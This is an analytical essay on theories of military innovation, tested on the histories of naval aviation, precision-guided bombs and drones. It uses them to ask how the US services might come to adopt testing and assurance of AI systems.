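The US Army's adoption of helicopters followed a similar course. In the 1950s, growing firepower and the threat of nuclear attack made concentrated ground troops look vulnerable. James Gavin, who had commanded paratroopers in the Second World War, and Hamilton Howze, the first director of Army aviation, used map exercises and war games to work out how units could move and fight by helicopter. The Army put officers through special flying classes, much as Moffett had used the observer course. In 1962 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, pressed the Army to be bolder. Rosen argues that McNamara only sped up a change whose ideas and officers were already in place, whereas a follower of Posen would treat his intervention as decisive. The sequence of events supports Rosen, though nobody can know how far the Army would have gone without McNamara's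 pressure.

Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier but then fell behind, and Rosen counts this as a failed innovation. In April 1918 the government merged the navy's air service into the new Royal Air Force, and most of the experienced naval fliers went with it. The RAF then shared control of the aircraft on British carriers until 1937, when Thomas Inskip, a government minister, recommended returning them to the navy. British naval aviation had supporters, but its officers had no secure path to high command, and the admirals fitted aircraft into their existing plans for the battle fleet.

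Careers are only one possible explanation for the British failure. The Royal Navy had also lost its most experienced aviators through a civilian decision, and it had no equivalent of the Naval War College at Newport, where many future American admirals studied or taught. British officers did not seek out posts at their own staff colleges. Hone and colleagues show that, despite weak aviation careers, the Royal Navy was first to develop the angled flight deck, the steam catapult and the mirror landing aid, which let carriers operate jets after 1945. The US Navy then adopted all three. A service may therefore be able to produce good techniques without a promotion pathway, but it probably needs one to reorganize itself around them.

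### Innovation during war and under technical uncertainty

Rosen gives separate explanations for innovation in wartime and for the creation of new weapons.

Rosen argues that the daily results of combat teach a service little if it is measuring the wrong thing. In the First World War, the British Army undervalued the tank while it judged success by how far the front line moved. The tank's value became clear once planners asked how many men were lost in wearing down the German army, and the battle of Cambrai in 1917 gave them a comparison. In the Second World War, the US submarine force replaced cautious captains with more aggressive younger ones, who sank large numbers of Japanese merchant ships, but the Navy was slow to see what the losses were doing to Japan's economy. American bombing analysts did study the enemy's economy, but with poor data, and they overrated attacks on ball-bearing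 factories and were late to recognize the importance of oil. Rosen concludes that wartime innovations usually arrive too late to have their full effect.

The problem of measurement applies to AI. Central Command's figure of 1,000 targets in 24 hours measures output. A headquarters that judges itself by the number of targets it generates will see every check on the software as a delay. If it counted how many of the targets it struck had been correctly identified by the software, it would have a reason to test the software. But someone would have to establish what each strike had hit, which is slow and sometimes impossible during a war.

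Officers choosing a weapon years ahead do not know what the enemy is building or what an untried technology will cost and be worth. Rosen therefore advises them to buy information first, by developing several alternatives as far as the prototype stage and delaying large purchases until they know more. The United States handled guided missiles roughly this way after 1945. When engineers found ways to make hydrogen bombs much smaller, long-range missiles became far more attractive, and the military still had the option of building them. The alternative is to buy weapons that can do a bit of everything, which Rosen thinks usually costs too much.

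Testing also gives a service information before it commits to a system, so an officer could defend assurance on these grounds without offering a new theory of victory. The argument is weaker for software than for missiles, because delaying the purchase of a thousand missiles saves a lot of money, while copying an AI model costs almost nothing. A service becomes committed to a model when a staff arranges its work around it, which can happen while people still describe its use as a trial.

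### Three problems with the carrier case

Civilians wrote the command rule, which is one problem for Rosen's argument. The rule came from a board that President Coolidge had appointed under Dwight Morrow, a banker, to settle a public quarrel over air power. The official notes, reproduced on the legal reference site CustomsMobile, trace it to section 3 of the 1926 act. The rule is still in the US Code, although Congress replaced the word "observer" with "naval flight officer" in 1970. Eight days after the 1926 act, Congress passed a law for the Army based on the same board's report. According to the U.S. Air Force's *1926 -- The U.S. Army Air Corps Act*, that law also specified who could command flying units.

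Rosen could reply that the Navy was already moving in that direction. In January 1925 an internal board under Admiral Edward Eberle had recommended a definite policy on assigning officers to aviation, and the 1926 law would have achieved little if Moffett had not been training people to fill the posts. This is a good defense of Moffett's importance, but Rosen's claim about civilians must still be narrowed. Civilians may be unable to pick the admirals, but they can decide who is eligible for which posts and what experience counts. In May 1928, for example, Congress let the Secretary of the Navy treat regular flying duty in airships as equivalent to the sea duty that naval officers needed for promotion.

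A second problem is that Rosen's cases are mostly successes. He says he found no clear American example of a bad innovation, but Moffett's bureau backed a candidate, rigid airships that could carry their own aircraft. The Navy ordered two, the *Akron* and the *Macon*, five months after Congress protected the careers of airship officers. Both crashed, the *Akron* in 1933 with Moffett aboard, and the Navy gave up on the idea. The case is relevant to Rosen's theory because airship officers had the same respected sponsor as the carrier pilots and some of the same help from Congress, although a defender of Rosen could object that they never had a route to high command. Rosen seems better at explaining why a service adopts an idea than at showing whether the idea is good. A service could likewise give AI testers secure careers, and they could still run the wrong tests.

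The third problem is that doctrine lagged behind the careers. Jones (2026) points out in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* that the Navy had seven carriers before Pearl Harbor but still planned for a decisive battle between battleships. Even when carriers succeeded in exercises, official reports dwelt on their operational shortcomings. In 1939 Admiral Ernest King, himself a qualified pilot, warned against using carriers for sustained strikes. The attack on Pearl Harbor then crippled the Pacific Fleet's battleships and left carriers as the fleet's main offensive weapon. Around Guadalcanal in 1942, the carriers operated singly or in loose pairs without a common way of defending themselves, and the Navy lost the *Wasp* and the *Hornet*. It was mid-1943 before the Navy issued doctrine that let commanders mix and regroup carriers freely.

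Friedman thinks the Navy had made most of the key decisions by 1933, including the one on the role of aviation. He and Jones can both be right if prewar decisions produced the ships and the pilots, and the Navy worked out how to use them together during the war. The Navy could not have improvised either the carriers or a generation of trained officers in 1942. But Rosen's distinction between peacetime and wartime innovation is hard to apply to this case, and King's caution suggests that promoting people from a new specialty doesn't guarantee new doctrine.

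### A sponsor, a theory and a set of tasks for assurance

If Rosen is right, advocates of AI assurance should first look for a sponsor, probably someone other than a tester. Moffett was useful to the pilots because he had commanded a battleship. Today's equivalent would be a general or admiral with a strong record in a combat branch who decides that untested AI will lose a war.

That officer would need a theory of victory in which tested systems win. One such theory might be that in a war between two forces that both depend on AI, each will jam, deceive and corrupt the other's systems. A commander who knows the conditions under which a system fails can switch to another method in time, while one who doesn't will keep trusting it and waste missiles on decoys. War games could test this theory, as the games at Newport did for carriers. One side would play with systems whose weaknesses it had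 measured, and the other would get newer systems sooner but without that knowledge. The sponsor would have to accept that the faster side might win. If it usually did, most officers would conclude that getting systems sooner matters more than testing them, and the case for assurance would have to rest on safety or law instead.

The theory would then have to become part of daily work. A watch officer might check at the start of each shift whether the test evidence for a targeting aid covers the current terrain and enemy jamming. Crews might hold timed drills in taking a failing system out of use and carrying on without it. Commanders would find such drills much easier to grade than an officer's "responsible use", and Rosen's account depends on the new tasks becoming a measure of who is good at the job.

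The timetable looks discouraging, because a service that began changing in 2027 and took as long as the carrier aviators did would finish in 2050. Companies release new AI models every few weeks, so nothing a lieutenant learns about a particular model will matter by then, but the habit of asking what the evidence covers might still be useful.

Moffett's own case suggests a faster route. He took a short course and qualified as an observer, though not as a pilot, less than three months after his bureau defined the role. A service could give a short course in AI assurance to colonels who are about to run a headquarters, and Congress could make the qualification a condition of command, as it did for carriers. The colonels would need to learn enough to ask for test results and understand a warning, but not enough to do the testing themselves.

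### Whether testers can follow the aviators

Test specialists would find it harder to follow the naval aviators' route. Aviators had their own weapons and could claim to sink ships without a battleship's help. In time they became a combat arm, which is the kind of change Rosen set out to explain. Testers support other people's weapons, and most of their work would count as reform in Rosen's terms because it helps a service perform missions it already accepts.

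The US Navy's helicopter crews are a useful comparison because they fly, but mostly in supporting roles. *The Beginning of the End* (Pretzinger, 2021), a thesis by a Navy helicopter pilot, reports that helicopters made up 35 percent of naval aviation in 2020, slightly more than tactical jets at 34 percent. But the helicopter community had struggled to gain influence, and that year Navy leaders approved a plan that would remove four helicopters from each carrier's air wing, a cut of more than 30 percent. Pretzinger applied five theories of innovation to the case, including Rosen's, and found that none was sufficient alone. Limits on the aircraft's speed and range may explain part of the decline. Still, the case suggests that a specialty can be large and useful for decades without gaining much power. Drone pilots have also had trouble with promotion, even though they operate weapons of their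 own.

In 1935 Congress gave engineers another route by authorizing the Navy to designate officers for "aeronautical engineering duty only". These officers could spend a career on aircraft design and production without competing with pilots for command at sea, but they gave up the prospect of commanding a fleet. A similar category for AI testers would be fairly easy to create and would keep expertise in the service. It would not by itself put anyone who understood testing in charge of operations. It also would not make testing attractive to the most ambitious officers, given what NDU Press (2017), the publishing arm of the National Defense University, calls the "overwhelming importance placed on operational experience" in officers' careers.

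The most promising arrangement would probably combine a small corps of career testers with an assurance qualification for combat officers, so that the people who receive a bad test result have some reason to act on it. Promotion records would show whether the arrangement was working. If officers who served a tour in testing reached colonel or Navy captain less often than comparable officers who did not, junior officers would notice, whatever the service's leaders said about the importance of assurance.

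## Cultural accounts, tested on precision weapons

Promotion boards reward the kind of work their members respect. Rosen says little about where that respect comes from, but cultural accounts of innovation try to explain it. Organizational culture means the beliefs people in a service share about its purpose and about what counts as good soldiering, seamanship or flying. Recruits learn these beliefs in training and senior officers enforce them, so two services with the same enemy and the same budget can want different things.

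Cultural accounts of military innovation make different claims that need separate tests. Elizabeth Kier argues that a service's beliefs limit the options its officers can see. Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff argue that services copy what they take to be professional practice abroad. Dima Adamsky argues that national habits of thought shape how a country uses a technology that other countries also have.

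### What French officers believed about conscripts

Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) compares French and British doctrine between the world wars. In France, the political left feared that a professional army would turn against the republic, while the right wanted long-service soldiers who would obey orders during unrest. The left won this dispute in 1928, when Parliament cut conscription to one year.

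French officers believed that only professional soldiers could carry out an offensive. They thought one-year conscripts could hold a prepared position under tight control but could not handle modern equipment or attack with any spirit. Through most of the 1920s, French war plans had called for a strike into Germany that would cut the country in two. In 1929, with one-year conscripts on the way, the plans became defensive. A growing threat is a poor explanation for the change, because Hitler was not yet in power and Germany had barely begun to rearm. One-year service did not make the change unavoidable either, since the German army had used reservists successfully in its attacks of 1914.

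Charles de Gaulle, then a little-known officer, proposed a separate armored force of 100,000 professionals, each serving six years. He wanted to bring back the offensive, but even he could not imagine conscripts carrying it out. The high command objected that his force would split the army in two, and the left suspected a coup in the making. In 1936 de Gaulle took his case to the politician Paul Reynaud. This scandalized fellow officers, and the next year the high command removed him from the promotion list. In Posen's theory, maverick officers and civilians force change together, but de Gaulle's alliance with Reynaud discredited him.

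In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, Porch disputes how much the doctrine mattered and blames the defeat on France and Britain's failure to carry out their doctrines well. If Porch is right, Kier could still be right about where French doctrine came from, but the case would be weaker evidence that culture causes defeats. Miller finds Kier persuasive on France but not on the United States, where neither party has feared that the other would use the army against it. That objection applies to the domestic politics in Kier's argument, and American officers can still hold beliefs that narrow their choices.

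### Copying, and the personalities of the American services

In Griffin's summary, Farrell and Terriff describe three routes to cultural change: senior leaders reshape the culture, an external shock forces it to change, or a service emulates other professional militaries. Emulation is the hardest to test because a service may also copy a successful military for purely practical reasons. Miller notes that the US Army borrowed in turn from the French, British, Germans and Russians, and that theorists who give culture no role would also expect this.

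The telling cases are those in which a service copies something that does not suit it, and Farrell found one in Ireland. The Irish had fought Britain mainly as guerrillas, yet after independence their officers built a small conventional army on British lines, though it had no hope of stopping a British invasion. They seem to have copied the British because they thought a proper army looked like that.

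The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military Culture Does Matter* (1999) traces much of the German victory of 1940 to changes that the army's chief made in the early 1920s. It warns that the effects of changing a military's culture can take decades to appear and may be accidental.

Carl Builder, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, applied the idea to the American services in *The Masks of War* (1989). In his account, the Navy reveres tradition and the independence of a captain at sea, and it judges its health by how many ships it has. The Air Force reveres technology and would rather have fewer aircraft than inferior ones. The Army sees itself as the nation's loyal servant and takes more pride in its soldiers' skills than in its machines. Builder knew these were caricatures, but they are specific enough to yield testable predictions.

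### The bridge at Thanh Hoa

Precision weapons are a good test for these theories because several countries knew about the same technology and responded differently.

The bridge at Thanh Hoa, 70 miles south of Hanoi, carried the only railroad in North Vietnam's panhandle, a main supply route for the war in the south. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Attempts To Destroy The Thanh Hoa Bridge* says that 79 American aircraft took part in a mission to destroy it on April 3, 1965. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 31 of them attacked the bridge with 750-pound bombs and small guided missiles, which one pilot said "bounced off". The next day 46 aircraft dropped about 300 bombs with no better result. By 1972 the Air Force and Navy had flown about 870 sorties against the bridge and lost 11 aircraft.

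On May 13, 1972, F-4 fighters hit the Thanh Hoa Bridge with 26 laser-guided bombs and knocked its western span off the concrete abutment. Trains could not cross for months. (Air University, the Air Force's education center, dates the laser strike to April, perhaps confusing it with an April 27 attack in which cloud forced the crews to use television-guided bombs.)

Engineers measure bombing accuracy by the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of a circle around the aim point that contains half the bombs. American bombers had a CEP of about 420 feet at the start of the Vietnam War. In combat trials in 1968, the 2,000-pound laser-guided bomb averaged 20 feet. If the bombs scatter evenly around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one lands within r feet is:

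P = 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

If only a hit within 30 feet will destroy a target, P is about 0.35 percent with the old bombs and 79 percent with the new ones. A commander needs 652 old bombs or two new ones for a 90 percent chance of at least one such hit. The advantage in combat was a little smaller than the formula predicts. An Air Force study rated laser-guided bombs 100 to 200 times as effective as conventional bombs against very hard targets.

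The CEP describes a typical bomb's accuracy but doesn't measure how far the worst ones miss. The Air Force dropped more than 10,500 laser-guided bombs between February 1972 and February 1973. About 5,100 were direct hits and another 4,000 had a CEP of 25 feet, which leaves roughly 1,400, or 13 percent, in neither group. A bomb that stops detecting the laser can land far from the target, which is very dangerous if there are houses nearby.

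Building these weapons did not require a theory of future war. In 1965 Colonel Joseph Davis, vice commander of the Air Force's proving ground in Florida, was looking for quick improvements for crews in Vietnam. Weldon Word, an engineer at Texas Instruments, proposed a kit with a seeker and fins that could bolt onto an ordinary bomb. One aircraft would shine a laser on the target, and another would drop the bomb, which would steer toward the reflection. Word offered a dozen prototypes for $99,000. Skeptical procurement officials asked for a competing design, which cost three times as much and did worse in tests. The finished bombs cost about $3,000 each, compared with $35,000 for the Navy's television-guided Walleye.

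Despite these results, the Air Force did not go all out for laser-guided bombs after Vietnam. The magazine's figures show how slowly guided weapons took over:

| War | Guided share of munitions |
|---|---|
| Vietnam | Less than 1% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 8% |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 35% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 68% |

Lasers do not work through cloud or smoke, which explains part of the delay in the first two decades more simply than a culture that preferred aircraft to bombs. The share jumped after the Air Force introduced a satellite-guided bomb in 1999, which was slightly less accurate but worked in any weather.

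### A revolution the Americans had built but not described

In *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), Adamsky describes how Soviet officers saw greater significance in the new weapons than the Americans who made them. According to his chapter *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, forecasters in Moscow announced in the mid-1970s that war was changing fundamentally for the third time in the century. They attributed the first change to mechanized armies and air forces, the second to nuclear missiles, and the third to sensors, computers and guided weapons, which would let an army see and strike deep behind the front.

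Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the Soviet General Staff in 1977, put officers known for writing about future war into key posts. They concluded that conventional strikes could approach the effect of tactical nuclear weapons, so a major war might stay conventional throughout. They also thought attack and defense were becoming less distinct, because a defender could hit the attacking army while it was still on the march. The General Staff produced its first plan for an entirely conventional war in 1983, and from 1984 Soviet forces rehearsed strategic defense on a large scale. But the Soviet military never fielded the linked system of sensors and weapons that the theory required.

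The United States had most of the hardware. In 1978 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, combined its work on guided weapons, sensors and command systems in a project called Assault Breaker, meant to stop Soviet tanks before they reached the front. But Adamsky argues in *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs* that most American officials saw the new weapons as a way to get more from existing forces, and did not rethink how to organize those forces or plan campaigns.

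The United States had access to the Soviet theory that new technologies would revolutionize warfare. The CIA translated a major Soviet book on the subject in 1974, and by the early 1980s its analysts were accurately describing the Soviet idea of linking reconnaissance with strike weapons. Yet American intelligence forecast that no combination of the new technologies would revolutionize warfare in the foreseeable future. Senior Pentagon officials concluded from the Soviet writings that the United States should buy more of these weapons because they worried Moscow. In the late 1980s, a small group around the strategist Albert Wohlstetter and Andrew Marshall, head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, took the Soviet theory seriously. In the early 1990s, Marshall and Andrew Krepinevich circulated a memorandum that introduced the Pentagon to what Americans came to call the "revolution in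 military affairs".

Israel was the first of the three countries to use precision weapons in battle and the last to develop a concept for them, according to *The Culture of Military Innovation*, the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of Adamsky's book.

Adamsky attributes the differences to national styles of thought. Soviet officers learned to look for broad historical breaks and to put theory before equipment. Americans treated security as a set of engineering problems. Israelis trusted improvisation and had little patience for theory.

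This striking pattern is weaker evidence than three separate cases would be because, as Farley (2010) points out in *Sunday Book Review*, these are parts of one story. The Soviets studied American weapons, and the Americans later studied Soviet theory. The Soviets may also have theorized first for a less cultural reason, which is that they were the weapons' intended targets. Adamsky replies that the Soviet discussion began before the West had settled on its deep-strike doctrines. He also reports the historian Azar Gat's objection that American and NATO doctrines for using the new weapons took shape at about the same time as the Soviet theory.

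National culture also has trouble explaining the exceptions. In 1978 William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, said that precision weapons had "the potential for revolutionizing warfare". Perry, Wohlstetter and Marshall shared a national culture with the colleagues they failed to persuade. A theory about particular offices and professions would explain this disagreement better. For example, intelligence analysts whose job was to count and compare Soviet weapons would naturally read a Soviet theory as information about weapons.

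### How accuracy became an obligation

In 1972 accuracy was mainly useful for destroying targets. It also made it possible to strike targets that had been too close to civilians, such as Haiphong's port, where foreign ships were anchored, and a large power plant beside a dam. Over the following decades, people came to expect a force that could hit one building to spare the one next to it, and to demand an explanation when it did not.

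Two strikes show why accurate bombs could not satisfy that expectation. On February 13, 1991, American aircraft put two laser-guided bombs into a bunker in Baghdad that planners believed was a command post. Hundreds of civilians sheltering inside died, and American commanders restricted strikes on the city for the rest of the war. In May 1999, an American bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military agency. In both cases the bombs hit where the crews had aimed them, but the information about the target was wrong.

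By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American staffs were formally estimating collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians and their property) before planned strikes. The Joint Chiefs' 2012 instruction on the method sets out five levels of analysis. The analyst first confirms what the target is and checks whether homes, hospitals or other protected places lie within the weapon's danger area. If they do, the analyst works through more detailed levels and looks for ways to reduce the danger, such as a smaller bomb or a different fuze. At the fifth level, the analyst also estimates how many civilians the strike will kill or injure. Riskier strikes generally need a more senior commander's approval. In 2003, a planned strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval.

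Several groups brought this about. After American soldiers massacred villagers at My Lai in 1968, the Pentagon set up a law-of-war program, and military lawyers gradually became a normal part of planning. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions required attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The United States never ratified it, but most of its allies did, and some allied governments insisted on reviewing targets during the Kosovo war. Human rights organizations investigated strikes and published the number of dead. Some of the pressure came from commanders such as General Stanley McChrystal, who restricted air strikes in Afghanistan in 2009 because he thought killing civilians was losing him the war.

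Collateral damage estimation is probably the closest parallel to AI assurance in the history of precision weapons. It slows down a strike that somebody wants, and its successes are invisible. Staffs still made it part of their planning. A commander who wanted to bomb near civilians needed the estimate to get permission, so the analyst was helping the commander get the strike approved.

It also shows how such a check can become ineffective. Air commanders said after the 2003 invasion that they had proposed more than 50 strikes above the 30-civilian threshold and that Rumsfeld had approved all of them. The approval figures alone don't show whether the procedure discouraged officers from proposing worse strikes or was just paperwork. The Joint Chiefs' instruction also warns that actual damage can differ from the estimate because of unreliable weapons and poor intelligence.

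### What Posen and Rosen can explain

Posen's theory best explains the 1970s, when Perry and other civilians funded guided weapons because the Soviet army outnumbered NATO's forces and the threat was plain. The theory explains the invention of the laser-guided bomb less well, because an Air Force colonel and a company engineer developed it without civilian leaders having to force anyone.

Collateral damage estimation is the hardest case for Posen's theory. Political leaders took a closer interest in individual targets during the 1990s, although the theory implies that civilian scrutiny of military plans should have relaxed after the Soviet Union collapsed. Perhaps they were able to do so because restraint in Kosovo did not endanger American survival. Posen could attribute the new rules to ordinary politics, which his theory does not cover, but that would mean the theory leaves out some causes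 of civilian intervention.

Rosen would probably call the laser-guided bomb a reform, because it helped the Air Force do a job it already accepted. The bomb's development fits his advice on new technology very well, because the Air Force bought cheap prototypes, compared designs and tried the winner in combat before committing to it.

The Soviet case is harder for Rosen's theory to explain. Ogarkov was a respected senior officer who had a theory of victory, promoted people who shared it and tested the ideas in exercises. A supporter of Rosen could reply that the Soviet leadership removed Ogarkov in 1984, well before his protégés could have risen to run the armed forces. But the Soviet electronics industry also lagged badly behind the West's, which no promotion system could have fixed.

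Cultural accounts offer a reason, which neither of the other theories does, why officers and politicians came to see an accurate bomb on the wrong building as a failure. But the new expectation that bombs should hit the right building probably would not have changed planning without lawyers, approval rules and embarrassed ministers to back it.

### The charge of circular reasoning

Critics often object that scholars infer a culture from the behavior they want to explain. For example, a scholar might conclude from an army's attack that it has an offensive culture, then use that culture to explain the attack. Such an explanation can never be proved wrong, because the scholar would have inferred a defensive culture if the army had defended instead.

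Kier responds by documenting the beliefs separately, and if possible beforehand. She looked at academy courses, training manuals, internal papers and military journals, and at which opinions got an officer into trouble. Her best evidence predates the First World War, well before the decision she wants to explain. French intelligence had reports that Germany would put reservists in its front line. French commanders dismissed them because they thought such troops unfit to attack, and underestimated the German offensive by 20 corps, at least 680,000 men. No army gains by making that mistake, so it is hard to argue that French officers only pretended to despise short-service soldiers in order to get a bigger professional army.

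The peace negotiations of 1919 provide another check. Britain and France both wanted a weak Germany but proposed opposite means. The French wanted to limit Germany to conscripts, whom they considered poor soldiers. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, feared that conscription would give Germany millions of trained men, and insisted on a small professional army. One would expect this disagreement if beliefs about soldiers partly shaped the two governments' proposals.

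Adamsky's evidence is mixed by this standard. The CIA's translations and forecasts, which carry dates, show that American officials had access to the Soviet theory but missed its importance. His lists of national traits are much looser. A taste for engineering could explain why Americans neglected theory, but it could equally have explained an American obsession with linking sensors to weapons if Americans had thought of it first.

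### Which beliefs would help assurance and which would hinder it

A fair cultural prediction about AI assurance has to start from beliefs that the services already hold. Several would help it.

Aviators accept that an engineer can ground an aircraft. Someone qualified must certify it as airworthy, and must do so again after a major modification. If aviators extend this acceptance to AI, they should do so first for software that flies aircraft. A drone's autopilot would then get careful assurance years before a language model at headquarters, which looks more like office equipment even when it proposes targets. Builder's description of the Air Force suggests that it should also be the service most comfortable with the engineering and most impatient to replace a tested model with a newer one.

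Command responsibility could either encourage or discourage the testing of AI systems. A naval captain answers for a collision even if he was asleep during it, and a captain who will answer for an AI system's mistakes has good reason to ask how it was tested. But a service can also use the principle to avoid testing, by reasoning that the human who approved the target is responsible for any error. The Navy seems likely to accept assurance as one of the captain's duties but resist a shore-based office that could overrule the captain. Its nuclear submarine force, which has long been subject to outside inspection, is an exception.

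Soldiers learn weapons safety in their first weeks. Anyone on a firing range who sees a danger, even a private, can call a cease-fire without first having to prove the danger is real. If the Army classed a targeting aid as a weapon, it could give a junior analyst the same right to stop it, but officers probably would not think of this if the aid were classed as an information system. Much may therefore depend on which existing category officers put AI into, as it did when French officers decided what kind of soldier a conscript was.

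Other beliefs would work against assurance. Officers learn to act on incomplete information and to prize initiative, so a colonel who stops to ask what the test evidence covers may look timid. They also value speed, which the current Pentagon leadership encourages. Troops distrust outside inspectors who find faults but do not share their risks. Units prepare for inspections by hiding problems, and there is no reason to think they would treat an AI test team differently. But pilots in Vietnam readily believed that their air-to-air missiles were unreliable, because they had watched them miss. Troops will probably find bad news about AI more persuasive from an operator who has seen it fail than from a civilian presenting data.

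The theorists' accounts also lead to different predictions. If Kier is right, a service will interpret an order to test AI through its existing beliefs. A service that values AI for its speed, for example, will automate the tests and keep its deadlines. If Farrell and Terriff are right, some services will set up AI test offices because respected allies have them, and the sign of imitation will be an office with an impressive title but few engineers and no power to reject a system. If Adamsky is right, Americans will build excellent testing tools long before they work out how a headquarters should fight using AI that it only partly trusts, and the first good account of that problem may appear in another country's military journals.

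These predictions are circular unless someone records each service's beliefs before it responds. A researcher could read this year's staff college courses, accident reports and service journals, write down how each American service should respond to a testing requirement, and compare those predictions with what the services have done five years later. The comparison would work best if all the services received the same order with similar money and deadlines. If the Army, Navy and Air Force responded similarly, their different beliefs would have mattered less than the order.

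## Service rivalry and change from the field, tested on drones

From 1996, the US Air Force kept its Predator drones continuously deployed for more than a decade, and it did not retire them until 2018. A theory based on pilots' beliefs would instead predict that the Air Force would reject an aircraft without a cockpit. Three other theories help explain what happened, based on competition between services, improvisation by units in the field, and the fit between what a technology requires and what an organization can supply.

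### Competition, improvisation and capacity

Harvey Sapolsky's *Polaris System Development* (1972) is a history of the US Navy's first submarine-launched nuclear ballistic missile. In the early 1950s, Air Force bombers had most of the nuclear mission and its funding. The Navy set up a special office for Polaris in late 1955, and the first submarine to carry the missile went on patrol five years later. Sapolsky attributed this speed partly to competition between the services. Owen Coté's 1998 dissertation compared Polaris with the Trident II, a more accurate missile that the Navy adopted more slowly, when it faced less of a threat from the Air Force. Coté concluded that rivalry can produce new doctrine even if no civilian forces the change.

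In this account, civilians matter mainly because they control the money the services compete for. Sapolsky's civilians can let two services bid, rather than having to override one as in Posen's theory. Rosen looks for the contest within a single service, where an established branch can hold back a new one. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* notes the counterargument that competition between services faces fewer barriers because the competitors are closer to equal. Unlike cultural accounts, the theory of service rivalry predicts that a service will take on work its officers find dull if a rival would otherwise get it.

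Adam Grissom's 2006 survey of the field drew attention to changes that senior leaders had not planned. In the Spanish Civil War, German crews turned their 88-millimeter antiaircraft guns on tanks. The German army reviewed its antitank weapons in 1937 and specifically rejected the 88 for that job, but units kept using it against tanks in the Second World War. Nina Kollars has studied similar improvisation by American soldiers, including the truck crews in Vietnam who bolted armor and machine guns to cargo trucks to survive ambushes. The Army did not keep the gun trucks after the war, and soldiers in Iraq had to improvise them again. After soldiers invent something in the field, the service still has to absorb it, which usually takes a senior officer with money.

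Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, from *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains who adopts an innovation and how fast, but not who starts it. In the theory, adoption depends on how much money the innovation requires and how much the organization has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, so few navies have them. Horowitz judges an organization's capacity to change by its spending on experiments, its age and how narrowly it defines its main task. Researchers can measure all three beforehand, so the theory avoids the charge of circular reasoning often made against cultural accounts.

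### From Aquila to an armed Predator

Drones had a poor record in the American services by 1990. The Air Force had disbanded its drone units in 1976, after Vietnam. The Army's Aquila, a small battlefield drone, became what Grant (2020), in *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015*, calls a billion-dollar, decade-long disaster. Congress cut off its funding in the 1988 defense bill and made the services share a program office under the Navy. In the following decades the Air Force passed over two advanced designs, DarkStar and the X-45. Grant, an Air Force officer, studied ten Air Force and Navy programs and found that the services tended to adopt a drone when it solved a military problem they already had and its funding was steady, and that most of the drones they adopted were simple.

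The Predator was a simple aircraft, essentially a glider with a snowmobile engine. Its designer, Abraham Karem, had developed its predecessors with money from DARPA. Its early sponsors were civilians. In *An Insider's Perspective on Innovation During Fiscal Austerity*, Strickland (2013) recalls working on the project for James Woolsey, who became head of the CIA in 1993. John Deutch, who became the Pentagon's acquisition chief that year, thought the services were behind on drones. *Air Force UAVs* (Ehrhard, 2010), the standard history, describes the Predator as having "virtually no service input".

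Posen's followers could cite Woolsey and Deutch as civilians who intervened. *Reluctant innovators* (DeVore, 2020) argues instead that politicians lacked the expertise to force drones on the military, and that competition from the CIA, the Army and the Navy's surface fleet made reluctant aviators accept them. Posen's followers have the better case on the Predator's origins, because the two officials were backing an aircraft that no service had asked for. DeVore's argument is stronger for what happened next. General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief, disliked how the Army was managing the Predator demonstration. In 1995 the Air Force, which had shown little interest in the Predator until the Army had it, sought exclusive rights to operate the aircraft.

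A review in the CIA's own journal criticizes *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2026), Schneider and Macdonald's book on why the United States built the drones it did, for leaving out the agency and so never testing the book's thesis on the most promising case. The CIA has an obvious interest in this view, but DeVore independently reaches a similar one of the agency's importance.

Arming the Predator was an Air Force project. According to Whittle (2011), General John Jumper, who led Air Combat Command, gave the job to Big Safari, an Air Force office that specialized in buying equipment quickly. A Predator first test-fired a Hellfire missile in January 2001 and first used one in combat on October 7 of that year, the opening night of the war in Afghanistan. Rosen's theory explains this step best, since the sponsor was a respected senior officer with a clear idea of the need. But Jumper armed the Predator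 without creating a career path for drone pilots, and the change took months instead of a generation.

Units in the field also contributed. At first, ground troops had to rely on someone describing the Predator's video over the radio. SLDinfo's *From Radio Shack to Revolution* describes how one man bought analog television parts, connected them to a laptop, pinned antennas to his vest and picked up the video directly. The Air Force developed the idea into ROVER, a receiver that spread through the force. In *War Upon the Map*, Lindsay (2006) observes that scholars generally assume contractors produce military information technology, although military personnel often help design it. Grissom's account fits ROVER well, including the stage at which the service takes over. ROVER also illustrates a weakness of improvised systems. Drones broadcast much of their video unencrypted, and in 2009 American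 officials acknowledged that militants in Iraq had been recording it with cheap commercial software.

Culture explains the Air Force's hesitation about drones better than its eventual acceptance of them. Lee, a political scientist, argues that the service's norms caused its "uneven and halting approach" to the Predator. Ehrhard's history documents decades of Air Force work on drones, and *The Big UAV Lie, Demolished*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, treats that history as proof that fighter pilots never resisted them. An association that supports the Air Force published both the magazine and the history, and Ehrhard was an assistant to the Air Force chief. Lee's and Ehrhard's accounts are compatible, because a service can fund drones for decades and still assign its best people to fighters.

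### The fight over everything above 3,500 feet

By 2007 the Army was planning to buy up to 132 of its own Predator variant, the Warrior. On March 5 the Air Force chief, General Michael Moseley, proposed that his service take charge of developing and buying all drones designed to fly at or above 3,500 feet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Drone War* (2007) reports that the Air Force estimated this would save about $1.7 billion. Brigadier General Stephen Mundt, responsible for Army aviation, pointed out that his helicopters also flew above 3,500 feet and "that does not mean they belong to the Air Force".

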